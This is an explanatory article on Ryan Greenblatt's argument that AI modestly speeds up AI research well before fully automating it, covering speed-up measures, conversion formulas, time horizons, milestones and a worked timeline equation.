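# Ryan Greenblatt's argument that AI speeds up AI research before fully automating it

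## What drives AI progress and how a speed-up is measured

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI systems speed up AI research well before they can do all of it. He thinks the speed-up is modest at first and grows as AIs get closer to doing everything. Greenblatt was for years chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure of their goals. Since autumn 2026 he has worked at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. His argument bears on whether and when there will be an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AIs improving AI make progress increasingly fast, far above today's pace.

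People who disagree about this often mean different things by "speed-up", so the quantities need some care.

### The inputs to AI progress

*AI research* covers all the work of developing better AI systems, including engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University and lists Greenblatt among its authors, splits the core of this work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets. The engineers' work is called *research engineering*, while the scientists' work depends more on *research taste*, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue and judging the results.

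Improving a model takes computing power as well as human or AI labour. Researchers have to test most ideas by training and running models, and the computing power they use for this is called *experiment compute*. Labour and experiment compute together produce *software progress*, meaning gains from better algorithms, data methods and code. An AI company then uses *training compute* to train the final models, and it also buys or collects more data for them.

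A single quantity, *effective compute*, combines most of this:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from software

A company can train a more capable model by buying more chips or by running better software on the same chips. Tom Davidson gives the example that one arithmetic operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software (*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy).

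Training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply, so their growth adds up when measured in powers of ten. In a September 2023 talk at the AI company Anthropic, Davidson used estimates from the research group Epoch AI that compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, or 0.6 powers of ten, and the efficiency of training algorithms by 0.4 powers of ten. Together, they increased effective compute tenfold a year, or by 1.0 powers of ten, two fifths of which came from software. If only software progress doubled in speed, the yearly gain would be 1.4 powers of ten, and AI progress as a whole would be 1.4 times as fast.

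Software's share of AI progress is uncertain. Davidson thought that improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, might matter as much as the training algorithms, which would raise software's share to slightly over half. Greenblatt assumed 40% in late 2024, but by April 2026 he thought it was "perhaps around 60% or 80%".

### Three measures of a speed-up

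The most visible measure is the time that AI saves on one task. The *labour speed-up* is how many times faster staff would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. The *overall speed-up*, which accounts for all inputs, is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI help.

A hypothetical example shows how much the three can differ. An engineer works 48 hours a week and used to spend 20 of them on routine code. With AI, that code takes her a tenth of the time, or two hours. The other 28 hours, which she spends on planning, meetings and tracking down odd results, are unchanged. She now finishes her old week's work in 30 hours, a speed-up of 1.6 times (48 divided by 30). Her employer would do equally well with an unaided engineer who worked 1.6 times as fast.

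The company as a whole gains less than that. Its research scientists work at their old pace, and her code waits in the same queue for chips as before. Suppose software progress therefore runs 1.25 times as fast as it would without AI (Greenblatt proposed a formula for this step in 2025). Suppose also that software accounts for 60% of AI progress, and that growth in training compute and data accounts for the other 40% and continues at the same pace. The overall speed-up is then 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.15.

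These numbers are close to Greenblatt's estimates for the spring of 2026. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he wrote that people at AI companies could do many specific tasks with three to ten times less of their own time, that the labour speed-up for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic was around 1.6, and that the overall speed-up was 1.15 or 1.2. These were his best guesses, given mostly without argument, and nobody has measured the last two directly.

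People who use the tools every day tend to report much larger gains. Greenblatt's explanation is that they estimate how long their current work would take without AI, but they have changed what they work on. Suppose the engineer fills her 18 free hours with charts and small tools, at which AI makes her ten times as fast. Her 48-hour week now contains work that would have taken 228 hours without AI, nearly five times as much. But she would never have spent 180 hours on those charts and tools, because they were not worth that much time. Greenblatt thinks the better question is how large a boost in her own speed she would accept in exchange for giving up the tools. His answer is 1.6 times, whereas asking how long her current work would take without AI might yield anything from 3 to 20. He adds that the code is generally sloppier and that fewer people understand it, which also somewhat reduces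 its value.

His formal definition comes from an earlier work, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (Greenblatt, 2024), where he set the baseline as staff who have only the AI systems that were public in January 2023. He allowed the company to spend as much on running AIs as on salaries, and gave the staff a reasonable time to adapt, such as six months. He preferred labour speed-up to overall speed-up as a measure of capability because overall speed-up depends on factors outside the AI, especially how much a shortage of compute slows research. He guessed at the time that a labour speed-up of 3 would give an overall speed-up of about 1.6, but that it could be anywhere from 1.4 to 1.8 depending on the effect of the compute shortage.

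A reader pointed out in the comments that the definition of labour speed-up is unclear about AIs used inside the training process, where they generate data and grade answers at volumes no human staff could match. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise. The reader worried that an AI could be mediocre at engineers' ordinary tasks but so good at mass-producing training environments that progress accelerates sharply while the measured labour speed-up stays low. Both thought this unlikely in the near term, but it is still a reason not to treat labour speed-up as a complete measure of what AI contributes.

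### Milestones on the way to full automation

At the near end of the scale, AIs give partial help, and humans choose the tasks and check the results. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

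A *superhuman coder* is a much later milestone. The term comes from the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and means an AI that does all research engineering better, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers. Such an AI could still need humans for research taste.

In early 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra defined further milestones on her blog Planned Obsolescence by imagining that all the humans leave. The table gives her tests as they apply to AI research, with Greenblatt's versions where he has his own.

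| Milestone | What happens to AI research if the humans leave |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | AIs keep making some progress, however slowly |
| Parity | Progress slows, but by less than if the company kept its people and went back to 2020-era AI |
| Full automation | Progress barely slows: by about 5% for Greenblatt, by less than 25% for Cotra |
| Supremacy | Progress gets faster, because the humans were in the way |

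The wording of the parity test, including its return to 2020-era AI, comes from Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026). Parity is a weaker condition than full automation, under which almost nothing depends on humans. At parity, humans may still be better than AIs at many important parts of the job, and losing them would hurt. Cotra admits that her 25% is arbitrary. She also warns that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast.

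Cotra's comparison with farming is useful for Greenblatt's argument because it shows that a technology can speed up labour greatly without being able to work independently. Tractors and combine harvesters multiply what a farmer can produce, and yields would collapse without them. Yet output would fall to zero if every farmer vanished, so farm machinery has not reached even adequacy. In early 2026 Cotra thought AI research was probably still in this position, because AI agents left to themselves would get stuck and progress would halt within weeks. But she said she would not be totally shocked to learn that AIs had already reached adequacy.

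### Time horizon

The most common measure of how far AIs have come along this path is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR has skilled people do a set of software and research tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve to the AI's success rate against the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of four hours means that the AI succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, however long the AI itself takes. Greenblatt notes that most of the variation is between tasks, some of which the AI can do and some of which it cannot, rather than between repeated attempts at the same task.

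A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate and the kind of task. In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated that the best public models had a horizon of a bit over an hour on METR's tasks at 80% success. At 50% success, their scores were too high for the test to be reliable. For ordinary engineering work inside Anthropic, weighted by its value, he guessed that on five-hour tasks the company's best internal model would do better about half the time than a randomly chosen engineer who knew the code. For large software projects that are easy to check and need no new ideas, he thought the 50% horizon was somewhere between a month and several years, because an AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes until the tests pass.

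So a horizon of months on one kind of task does not imply that an AI can replace a researcher for months. Greenblatt thinks fairly little AI research is both cheap to check and requires no new ideas. Experiments are often expensive, and someone has to judge whether the idea was good and what the result means. In 2024 he said he was not confident that horizon length would be the key variable, and the gaps between these figures seem to support his caution.

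### From Good's feedback loop to partial automation

The underlying idea dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good foresaw an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. In his version, the loop starts only once the machine has surpassed its makers.

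Cotra (2023), in *AIs accelerating AI research*, pointed out that researchers could delegate some of their work to existing models and so design the next generation sooner, starting a feedback loop before any AI was superhuman. Davidson's 2023 report estimated how long a similar process would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that AI capable of every task would need 10,000 times more effective compute to train. In his model, AIs built along the way take over part of the research on software and chips, so effective compute grows faster and the remaining progress takes less time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises the result as about three years from 20% to 100%, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

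Whether such a loop accelerates or fades depends largely on the *returns parameter*, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Davidson did not claim to know which would happen, but he told his audience at Anthropic in September 2023 that AI had already begun to speed up AI progress through coding assistants, chip design and the use of models to help train other models. He called the effect minor, expected it to grow, and urged AI companies to measure it by tracking the pace of software progress and by running surveys and randomised trials on their own employees.

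## Greenblatt's 2025 argument that early gains are real but modest

In late summer 2025, Greenblatt wrote several posts against the view that full automation was less than three years away. AI progress that year had been fast, but he saw no large jump. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. He guessed that the doubling time would settle at around 170 days. He lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

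One reason people gave Greenblatt for expecting the trend to bend upwards was that AIs would soon manage engineering tasks that take a person a full working day, and that such AIs would speed up AI research enough to bring full automation much closer. Greenblatt answered this in a September 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog. When a reader asked whom he was arguing against, he said mostly some AI company employees with shorter timelines than his own. He agreed with them that AIs would probably speed up AI progress massively at some point, but disagreed about how capable the AIs would have to be first.

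### AIs that can do a day's work

Greenblatt considered hypothetical "8-hour AIs", which complete reasonably self-contained eight-hour engineering tasks inside an AI company about half the time. He defined a task's length by how long it would take randomly chosen research engineers at the company, using only what they already know from their jobs. A task counts as eight hours or less if a fifth of them would finish it in that time. The definition is therefore based on a fairly quick engineer, and a typical colleague might take longer or fail.

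Real tasks inside a company are probably harder for AIs than benchmark tasks of the same length, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks would not yet be an 8-hour AI. Greenblatt assumed a factor of two, so that an 8-hour AI would need a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks. He calculated that, with a doubling every 170 days, AIs would reach that horizon in about 1.3 years, around the end of 2026. (The 1.3 years amount to 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold rise from roughly 2.3 hours.) He described the factor of two as charitable to his opponents and expected 8-hour AIs somewhat later.

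METR's measurements soon rose faster than the 170-day trend. METR revised its estimates in January 2026, and the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* put the new rate of growth at about tenfold a year. At that pace, a sevenfold rise takes ten months instead of sixteen. This changes only when 8-hour AIs would arrive, and the main part of Greenblatt's argument concerns what they could do for a company once they existed.

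### How much faster engineers would work

Greenblatt guessed that 8-hour AIs would make research engineering about twice as fast once engineers had some time to adapt, and thought it would be hard to get beyond four times as fast. Both figures refer only to the speed-up of engineers' labour. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a follow-up from the same autumn, he clarified that they cover meetings and software design as well as coding.

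His main reason for putting a low limit on the speed-up is *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer science that when only part of a job gets faster, the rest limits the overall gain. If an AI fully automates the tasks that fill half of an engineer's working hours and the other half stays the same, she becomes twice as fast, however quickly the AI works. For a fourfold speed-up, it has to automate three quarters of her hours, and the remaining quarter has to cover both everything the AI cannot do and the time she spends explaining tasks and checking results. That would be hard for an AI that fails at half of the day-long tasks it tries, even when they are self-contained.

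Engineers can also do more of the work that now takes little effort, such as making charts and small tools, or start projects that used to be impractical. Greenblatt accepted that AIs could make up for some of their limitations this way and that their speed was a key advantage, but he saw no strong reason to expect a huge effect at this level of capability.

The little evidence available in 2025 was consistent with a modest speed-up. Anthropic staff quoted in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report published with the model) estimated that AI sped up their work by 20–40%. Greenblatt guessed that AIs were writing more than half of the code the company kept at the time. He thought even 20% was a generous estimate for engineering, and that there was some chance AI was slowing engineers down.

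As a rough check, he drew a curve from that 20% gain to a 60-fold speed-up at the superhuman coder, which he assumed for this check was five years away. If the gain grows exponentially between these points, engineering is 1.9 times as fast after 1.3 years. Greenblatt had little confidence in this method because the 60 depends largely on how fast AIs can run. Changing that number has little effect at 1.3 years, though, since a 20-fold speed-up gives 1.7 and a 200-fold speed-up gives 2.2. The result depends more on when the superhuman coder arrives. If it is three years away, the same curve gives 3.4, close to his ceiling, so the check will not reassure someone who already expects full automation of engineering soon.

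A reader at Redwood Research raised a different problem, asking how AIs could do eight-hour tasks but not longer ones. An AI project manager should be able to split a long project into eight-hour pieces and hand them out, and the reader weakly guessed that most work could be split this way. Whether this works depends on whether the AIs can tell when a piece has gone wrong. If each piece succeeds half the time and nobody notices the failures, a five-piece project succeeds about 3% of the time. The odds are far better if the AIs can test each piece and try again.

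Greenblatt had underestimated this. In 2026 he wrote for Redwood Research that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long. So the reader was largely right about that kind of work. The objection does less to weaken the estimate for research engineering as a whole, since much of that work is expensive or difficult to check.

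### From faster engineers to faster progress

Even a doubling of engineering speed is some way from a doubling of AI progress. Greenblatt converts one into the other in three steps. With E for the engineering speed-up:

labour speed-up L = E^0.7

software speed-up S = L^0.6

overall speed-up = 0.65 × S + 0.35

The first step is needed because speeding up engineering alone does not make research scientists faster. An exponent of 1 would mean that engineering was all of the labour in AI research, and an exponent of 0 would mean that it contributed nothing. Greenblatt chose 0.7 because he thinks engineering is most of the labour. He also credits engineers with some progress that might look like the scientists' work, because engineers build the tools that everyone else uses for research.

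The second step accounts for experiment compute, which does not grow just because staff work faster. Greenblatt chose 0.6 because he expects faster labour to matter somewhat more than compute. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, describes a company where faster coding would not keep the chips busier, because they already run one team's experiments while another team writes code or studies its results. Faster engineers then have to get more out of the same chips. Greenblatt thinks they can, because good engineering lets them run more and better experiments, with less compute each.

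The third step counts software only in proportion to its share of overall progress, as in the previous section's example. Greenblatt used 65% as an upper figure for this share but thought 55% more likely. He left spending on data out of the calculation.

If engineers are twice as fast, the labour speed-up is 2^0.7 = 1.62. Software progress is then 1.62^0.6 = 1.34 times as fast, and the overall speed-up is 0.65 × 1.34 + 0.35 = 1.22. The table shows the same calculation for larger engineer speed-ups.

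| Engineering speed-up | Labour speed-up | Software speed-up | Overall, software share 65% | Overall, software share 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 17.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

With these constants, engineering has to become about nine times as fast before overall AI progress doubles in speed. Greenblatt's ceiling for 8-hour AIs is less than half that. Software's share makes little difference at this end of the table. Even at 80%, the top of the range he gave in April 2026, doubling engineers' speed would raise the overall speed-up only to about 1.3.

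Greenblatt called these constants "somewhat charitable", and his own central estimates were lower. He put the overall speed-up from 8-hour AIs at 1.15, and the speed-up at the 1.3-year mark at 1.1, because he expected such AIs to come later than that and companies to need time to adapt. In the follow-up for Redwood Research, he wrote that even engineers who are effectively ten times as fast might make AI progress only around 70% faster, whereas the table shows it about doubling. He did not list the constants behind these figures, but a software share of 55% and a combined exponent of 0.35, rather than 0.42 (0.7 × 0.6), would reproduce both the 1.15 and the 70%. With those values, engineering would have to be about 19 times as fast for overall progress to double.

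The formula is a version of the *Cobb–Douglas production function* from economics, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. Doubling one input therefore always multiplies output by the same factor, however scarce the other inputs are. This overstates the gains from very large speed-ups. If engineers kept getting faster while the scientists did not, the company would eventually run short of ideas worth testing, and even faster engineering would add almost nothing. Greenblatt acknowledged this and considered the formula reasonable only for moderate speed-ups.

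He nevertheless tested his formula on a very large engineering speed-up, for which another estimate existed. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman coder as an AI that a company could run on 5% of its compute, with 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best coder. They suppose that this would make coding as a whole about 100 times as fast. But researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next, and a superhuman coder would not speed up those parts much. Kokotajlo and Lifland's best guess was that software progress would be five times as fast. Greenblatt's formula gives a speed-up of about 5.5 times when engineering is 60 times as fast.

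The match is weak support because the two estimates rely on similar reasoning, as Greenblatt noted, and nobody has observed a superhuman coder at work. He also thought 5.5 was a little high. He expected about 3.5 from faster engineering alone, with the AI's help on other kinds of work raising the figure to 5. A figure of 3.5 would need a combined exponent of only 0.31, which is lower than the 0.35 that fits his smaller estimates, as expected if scientists become the bottleneck.

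Greenblatt made a second estimate by drawing a curve from the overall speed-up in 2025 to the one he expected at the superhuman coder, which gave a speed-up of 1.14 after 1.3 years. That winter, forecasters with shorter timelines moved closer to his view. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the older model had. The project said this was in significant part because it now expected less speed-up before full automation.

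### How the speed-up could be much larger

Greenblatt put the chance that 8-hour AIs would more than double the pace of AI progress at about 15%, excluding AIs that have some other, much stronger ability relevant to AI research. About 7 percentage points of this came from the possibility that AIs would do something quite different from the work of human employees, which the conversion formula does not cover.

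His example was training data. AI companies train their models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. This requires *environments*, which are tasks with a way of scoring the result. If AIs could build large numbers of good environments, the next models would learn more from them and build better ones.

He had given his reasons for doubting this in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). The post mainly replied to people who thought that AI companies had so far used poor RL environments and would leap ahead once they had good ones. In his view, the trend already included such improvements, because companies had been getting better environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, and this was part of why time horizons had grown as they did. Many of the advances behind a steady trend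 look to insiders as though they should break it. He counted perhaps two in the previous twenty years that did break the trend: deep learning at scale, and possibly the scaling up of generative pretraining, which began with GPT-1.

He applied the same reasoning to environments built by AIs. He expected the gain to arrive gradually, because AIs would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build good ones mostly by themselves. He guessed that human engineers take perhaps a few days to build a good environment of a new kind, so an AI would need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% reliability to build one mostly by itself. On his trend, AIs would reach that horizon in about three years.

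Companies also don't depend on AIs to build environments. Greenblatt estimated that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion in 2025. A twentieth of that is more than $1 billion, enough to pay for a million environments at $1,000 each. Cheaper environments built by AIs would thus replace ones that companies could already buy, although Greenblatt expected companies to need time to spend that much well.

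A reader of that post found Greenblatt's position slightly inconsistent. Greenblatt expected "substantial gains" from AIs that help to build environments, and the reader thought this was a plausible way for AIs to improve themselves and should count for more in his forecast. Greenblatt did not dismiss the idea, since he gave such mechanisms 7 percentage points shortly afterwards. This part of his argument also relies most on judgement. He admitted that he could not say how capable AIs must be to help build environments, and that it was hard to tell whether AI-built environments had already sped up progress.

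### Years of heavily assisted engineering

If engineering speeds up well before AI progress does, AI companies will work very differently for a period before full automation arrives. Greenblatt expected this period to last roughly one and a half to four years. He admitted that this follows almost trivially from longer timelines and reasonably smooth progress, but said he had not fully thought through the consequences before.

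Greenblatt expected the last stretch before full automation of engineering to be slow for several reasons. METR measures AIs against good software engineers, whereas full automation of engineering means beating the best research engineers at their hardest tasks. In many fields, AIs have taken more than a year to get from the level of a decent professional to that of the very best. He also expected what he called last-mile problems, a long tail of skills that most medium-length tasks don't require and that are especially hard to train. In August 2025, he estimated in a piece for Redwood Research that it would take about two years to get from 80% reliability on month-long benchmark tasks to full automation of engineering, even with help from AIs. He expected full automation of AI research to take roughly another three months to a year and a half after that.

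In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt gave this a probability of about 6%. For Redwood Research he worked out what would have to happen first if Anthropic were right. Engineers would be almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and AIs would do virtually all research engineering by December. His own median forecast for the end of 2026 was that engineers would be 1.75 times as fast and AIs could typically do tasks of nearly a day. By the conversion formula, that means an overall speed-up of a little under 1.2. He was far from certain, and gave a 15% chance that engineers would be more than ten times as fast by then.

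He predicted that many people would misread this period, and that some would conclude the intelligence explosion had already happened and done no harm. They would see AIs doing much of the engineering at AI companies, notice that capabilities were not growing explosively, and decide that a shortage of compute, or whichever bottleneck they believed in, was the reason. Greenblatt objected that he and many others had predicted a massive speed-up only at full automation. For the stage when AIs could do research engineering cheaply and about 30 times as fast as people, they had predicted that overall progress would be about three times as fast. He expected confusion because engineers working four times as fast would look extremely impressive, and people would mistake this for the more advanced stage they had heard about. He thought something similar had happened with the term "AGI", which some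 people had come to use for systems far weaker than it originally implied.

He did concede that a long period of this kind would count against some predictions, above all those of a very abrupt takeoff.

Greenblatt expected others, particularly inside AI companies, to make the opposite mistake. They would see the same impressive automation and announce that full automation was only months away, when a better-informed view would be that it probably needed at least another year. He expected these false alarms to continue for more than a year. He still considered strong concern about the following two years justified in those circumstances, and thought it might be extremely hard to rule out a very high level of risk from the next training run.

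He hoped that researchers would use these years to measure how AI changes AI research, and that governments and companies would become more willing to pay for expensive experiments. But he noted that other changes during the same period could get in the way, and that lessons from partial automation may not carry over to full automation. The current approach to AI could even stall after transforming engineering, leaving progress at an ordinary pace for a long time. A reader at Redwood Research worried that the companies would not be open about how much they had automated.

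The pace of progress in those years is also weak evidence of how severe the bottlenecks are. Suppose that compute and human judgement hold research back much more than Greenblatt thinks, so that the combined exponent in the formula is 0.2 instead of 0.42. When engineers are four times as fast, the overall speed-up is then 1.2 instead of 1.5, a difference that would be hard to detect because the field's pace varies from year to year anyway. When engineers are 60 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1.8 instead of 4.0.

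## How a growing speed-up shortens the wait for full automation

Even a modest speed-up brings full automation closer, and the speed-up grows as AIs improve. In September 2025, Greenblatt estimated that this feedback loop would shorten the wait for a superhuman coder by around 30%, with much of the reduction coming shortly before one is developed.

### The curve and its equation

Greenblatt drew a curve between two points. For 2025, he assumed that AI made engineers 1.2 times as fast, which his formula converts to an overall speed-up of about 1.05. He thought this was reasonable but a bit high. For the superhuman coder, he used Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate that software progress would be five times as fast. If software accounts for 65% of AI progress, the overall speed-up is 0.65 × 5 + 0.35 = 3.6. He assumed that reaching the superhuman coder would take five years without AI help.

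Between these points, he let the gain over the unaided pace grow exponentially. It rises from 5% to 260%, a factor of 52. Let Y be the amount of progress since 2025, counted in years at the unaided pace. The overall speed-up is then

1 + 0.05 × 52^(Y/5)

so the gain multiplies by about 2.2 with each year of progress. At Y = 2, the speed-up is 1.24.

Greenblatt anticipated an objection to stopping there. Because AI is already helping, the field will have made more than two years of progress after two calendar years, and the speed-up will be higher than 1.24. To account for this, he used the speed-up as the rate at which progress accumulates. With t for calendar years:

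dY/dt = 1 + 0.05 × 52^(Y/5)

The equation has an exact solution. Write k for ln(52)/5, about 0.79, so that 52^(Y/5) becomes e^(kY), and put the two variables on opposite sides:

dt = dY / (1 + 0.05e^(kY))

The fraction 1/(1 + 0.05e^(kY)) is the same as 1 − 0.05e^(kY)/(1 + 0.05e^(kY)). The first part integrates to Y, and the second to (1/k) ln(1 + 0.05e^(kY)). Since t = 0 when Y = 0, the result is

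t = Y − (1/k) ln[(1 + 0.05e^(kY)) / 1.05]

The first term is the wait without help from AI, and the second is the time AI saves. For the superhuman coder, Y is 5 and the fraction inside the logarithm is 3.6/1.05. The saving is 1.23/0.79 = 1.56 years, which leaves a wait of 3.44 years. Greenblatt gives the wait as around 3.5 years.

### When the time is saved

| Progress made (years at the unaided pace) | Overall speed-up at that point | Calendar years elapsed | Months taken by the latest year of progress |
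|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.93 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 1.79 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 2.52 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 2.18 | 3.08 | 6.7 |
| 5 (superhuman coder) | 3.60 | 3.44 | 4.4 |

The speed-up reaches about 1.15 after 1.3 calendar years and 1.3 after two years. AI progress doubles in speed after almost three years, and the superhuman coder arrives about five months later. The last two of the five years' worth of progress account for more than two thirds of the time saved. Greenblatt can therefore consistently claim that AI help matters a great deal for timelines and will be hard to notice for years.

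The calculation stops short of full automation. Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated how long it would take to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that can do the whole job of the best human AI researchers. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder could already do it. If it couldn't, they guessed that humans would need about four years (80% range 1.5 to 10) without AI help and with a fixed supply of computing power. They assumed that software progress would speed up from 5 to 25 times the human pace during this step, and their simulation gave a median of 0.3 years. A group of professional forecasters gave 0.55 years.

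On these numbers, AI help shortens the wait between the superhuman coder and full automation by roughly nine tenths, compared with about a third for the wait before the superhuman coder. But Kokotajlo and Lifland warn that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

### Changing the assumptions

Greenblatt tested his result by changing the speed-up at the start and end of the period. The superhuman coder arrives about half a year sooner if either the overall speed-up in 2025 was already 1.2 or the speed-up when the superhuman coder arrives is 8 instead of 3.6. The table shows other variations, all with the superhuman coder five years away at the unaided pace.

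| Assumption | Progress doubles in speed after | Superhuman coder after |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's curve, from 1.05 to 3.6 | 3.0 years | 3.4 years |
| Starts at 1.2 | 2.1 years | 2.9 years |
| Ends at 8 | 2.4 years | 2.9 years |
| Starts at 1.2 and ends at 8 | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| Ends at 1.8 | not before the superhuman coder | 4.0 years |
| From 1.05 to 3.6, whole speed-up grows exponentially | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
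| From 1.05 to 3.6 in a straight line | 1.3 years | 2.4 years |

The conversion formula gives the end point of 1.8 when shortages of compute and human judgement severely limit research. Even then, AI shortens the wait for full automation by about a year.

The five-year distance is also a guess, but it does not affect the percentage saved, which on Greenblatt's curve depends only on the speed-ups at the start and end. AI help therefore saves 31% of the wait whether the superhuman coder would take three years or ten without it, so a ten-year wait would shrink to 6.9 years.

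The shape of the curve affects the wait more than either of the changes Greenblatt tried. In the last two rows of the table, the speed-up keeps his end points but grows earlier, which shortens the wait by eight to twelve months.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the *AI 2027* project, makes a similar calculation, measuring the distance to the superhuman coder in months of progress at the 2024 pace. It lets the whole speed-up grow exponentially, whereas Greenblatt does this only for the gain above 1. A physicist who writes as titotal extended the curve back to 2022 (*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, 2025) and got a speed-up of about 0.6, which would mean that AI was making research much slower. If the curve passed through 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, it would reach only 1.17 at the superhuman coder.

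In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters rejected most of titotal's other criticisms but agreed that their code for this step had a bug. Fixing it pushed back their median date for the superhuman coder by about nine months.

Greenblatt's curve passes this test because its speed-up approaches 1 going back in time, but that is only weak support for the part of the curve that lies ahead. The gain so far is around 5%, and even that figure is in considerable doubt, so no data can distinguish his curve from a straight line. The only reason to expect a late rise is his argument that researchers will still be short of compute and good judgement when AIs speed up engineering.

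### If growth in compute slows

The equation also assumes that everything other than AI help keeps improving AI at the 2025 pace. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists several reasons why that pace might not continue, including limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. In April 2026 Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that he expected growth in compute to start slowing within about three years, and that shortages of memory chips might be an early sign. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that this growth would halve from 2029. On Greenblatt's 2025 numbers, the superhuman coder would arrive in early 2029, so the slowdown could begin just as AI help was becoming substantial.

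*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much such a slowdown would matter. In its model, an AI's time horizon depends on effective compute, and software improves only as fast as growing experiment compute allows. Slower compute growth therefore delays progress both by making training runs smaller and by slowing software improvement. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AIs would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029.

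The model by Whitfill and colleagues leaves out the feedback in Greenblatt's equation. It assumes that labour contributes nothing to software progress, so AIs that do more research cannot speed it up. They acknowledge that this rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. They also tried a version in which labour matters and the number of staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But it counts only human staff, and AI labour could grow much faster.

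Combining the two approaches gives a rough estimate of how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay the superhuman coder. Suppose that compute growth halves two years into Greenblatt's scenario. If this affects only training runs, and software progress continues as before, the coder arrives after 3.6 years, about two months later than it otherwise would. If software progress halves as well, the coder arrives after 4.9 years, which cancels nearly all the time AI had saved. If the slowdown begins a year later, the coder arrives after 3.9 years even if software progress halves, because little progress remains to be made by then.

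AI help also saves more time if progress slows down. If the pace of all progress halved after two years, the original five-year wait would stretch to eight years without AI help, but only 4.9 years with it. AI would then save about three years, compared with one and a half without the slowdown.

How much software progress would slow depends on whether AI labour can replace experiment compute. Lifland and Jurkovic faced a similar question about a slowdown in the growth of the human research workforce. Suppose that AI has made progress four times as fast as humans alone would, and the human contribution then halves. The pace falls from 4 to 2 if AI multiplies what humans do, but only to 3.5 if AI's work adds to theirs. They had no firm basis for choosing between the two, so they took the geometric mean, about 2.6.

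### Counting the same speed-up twice

In the April 2026 piece for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that AIs had turned out to be more useful than he had expected, which led him to expect faster progress that year. He also warned against counting the speed-up twice. His forecasts had always assumed that progress would speed up as full automation approached, so this was not a further reason to shorten them.

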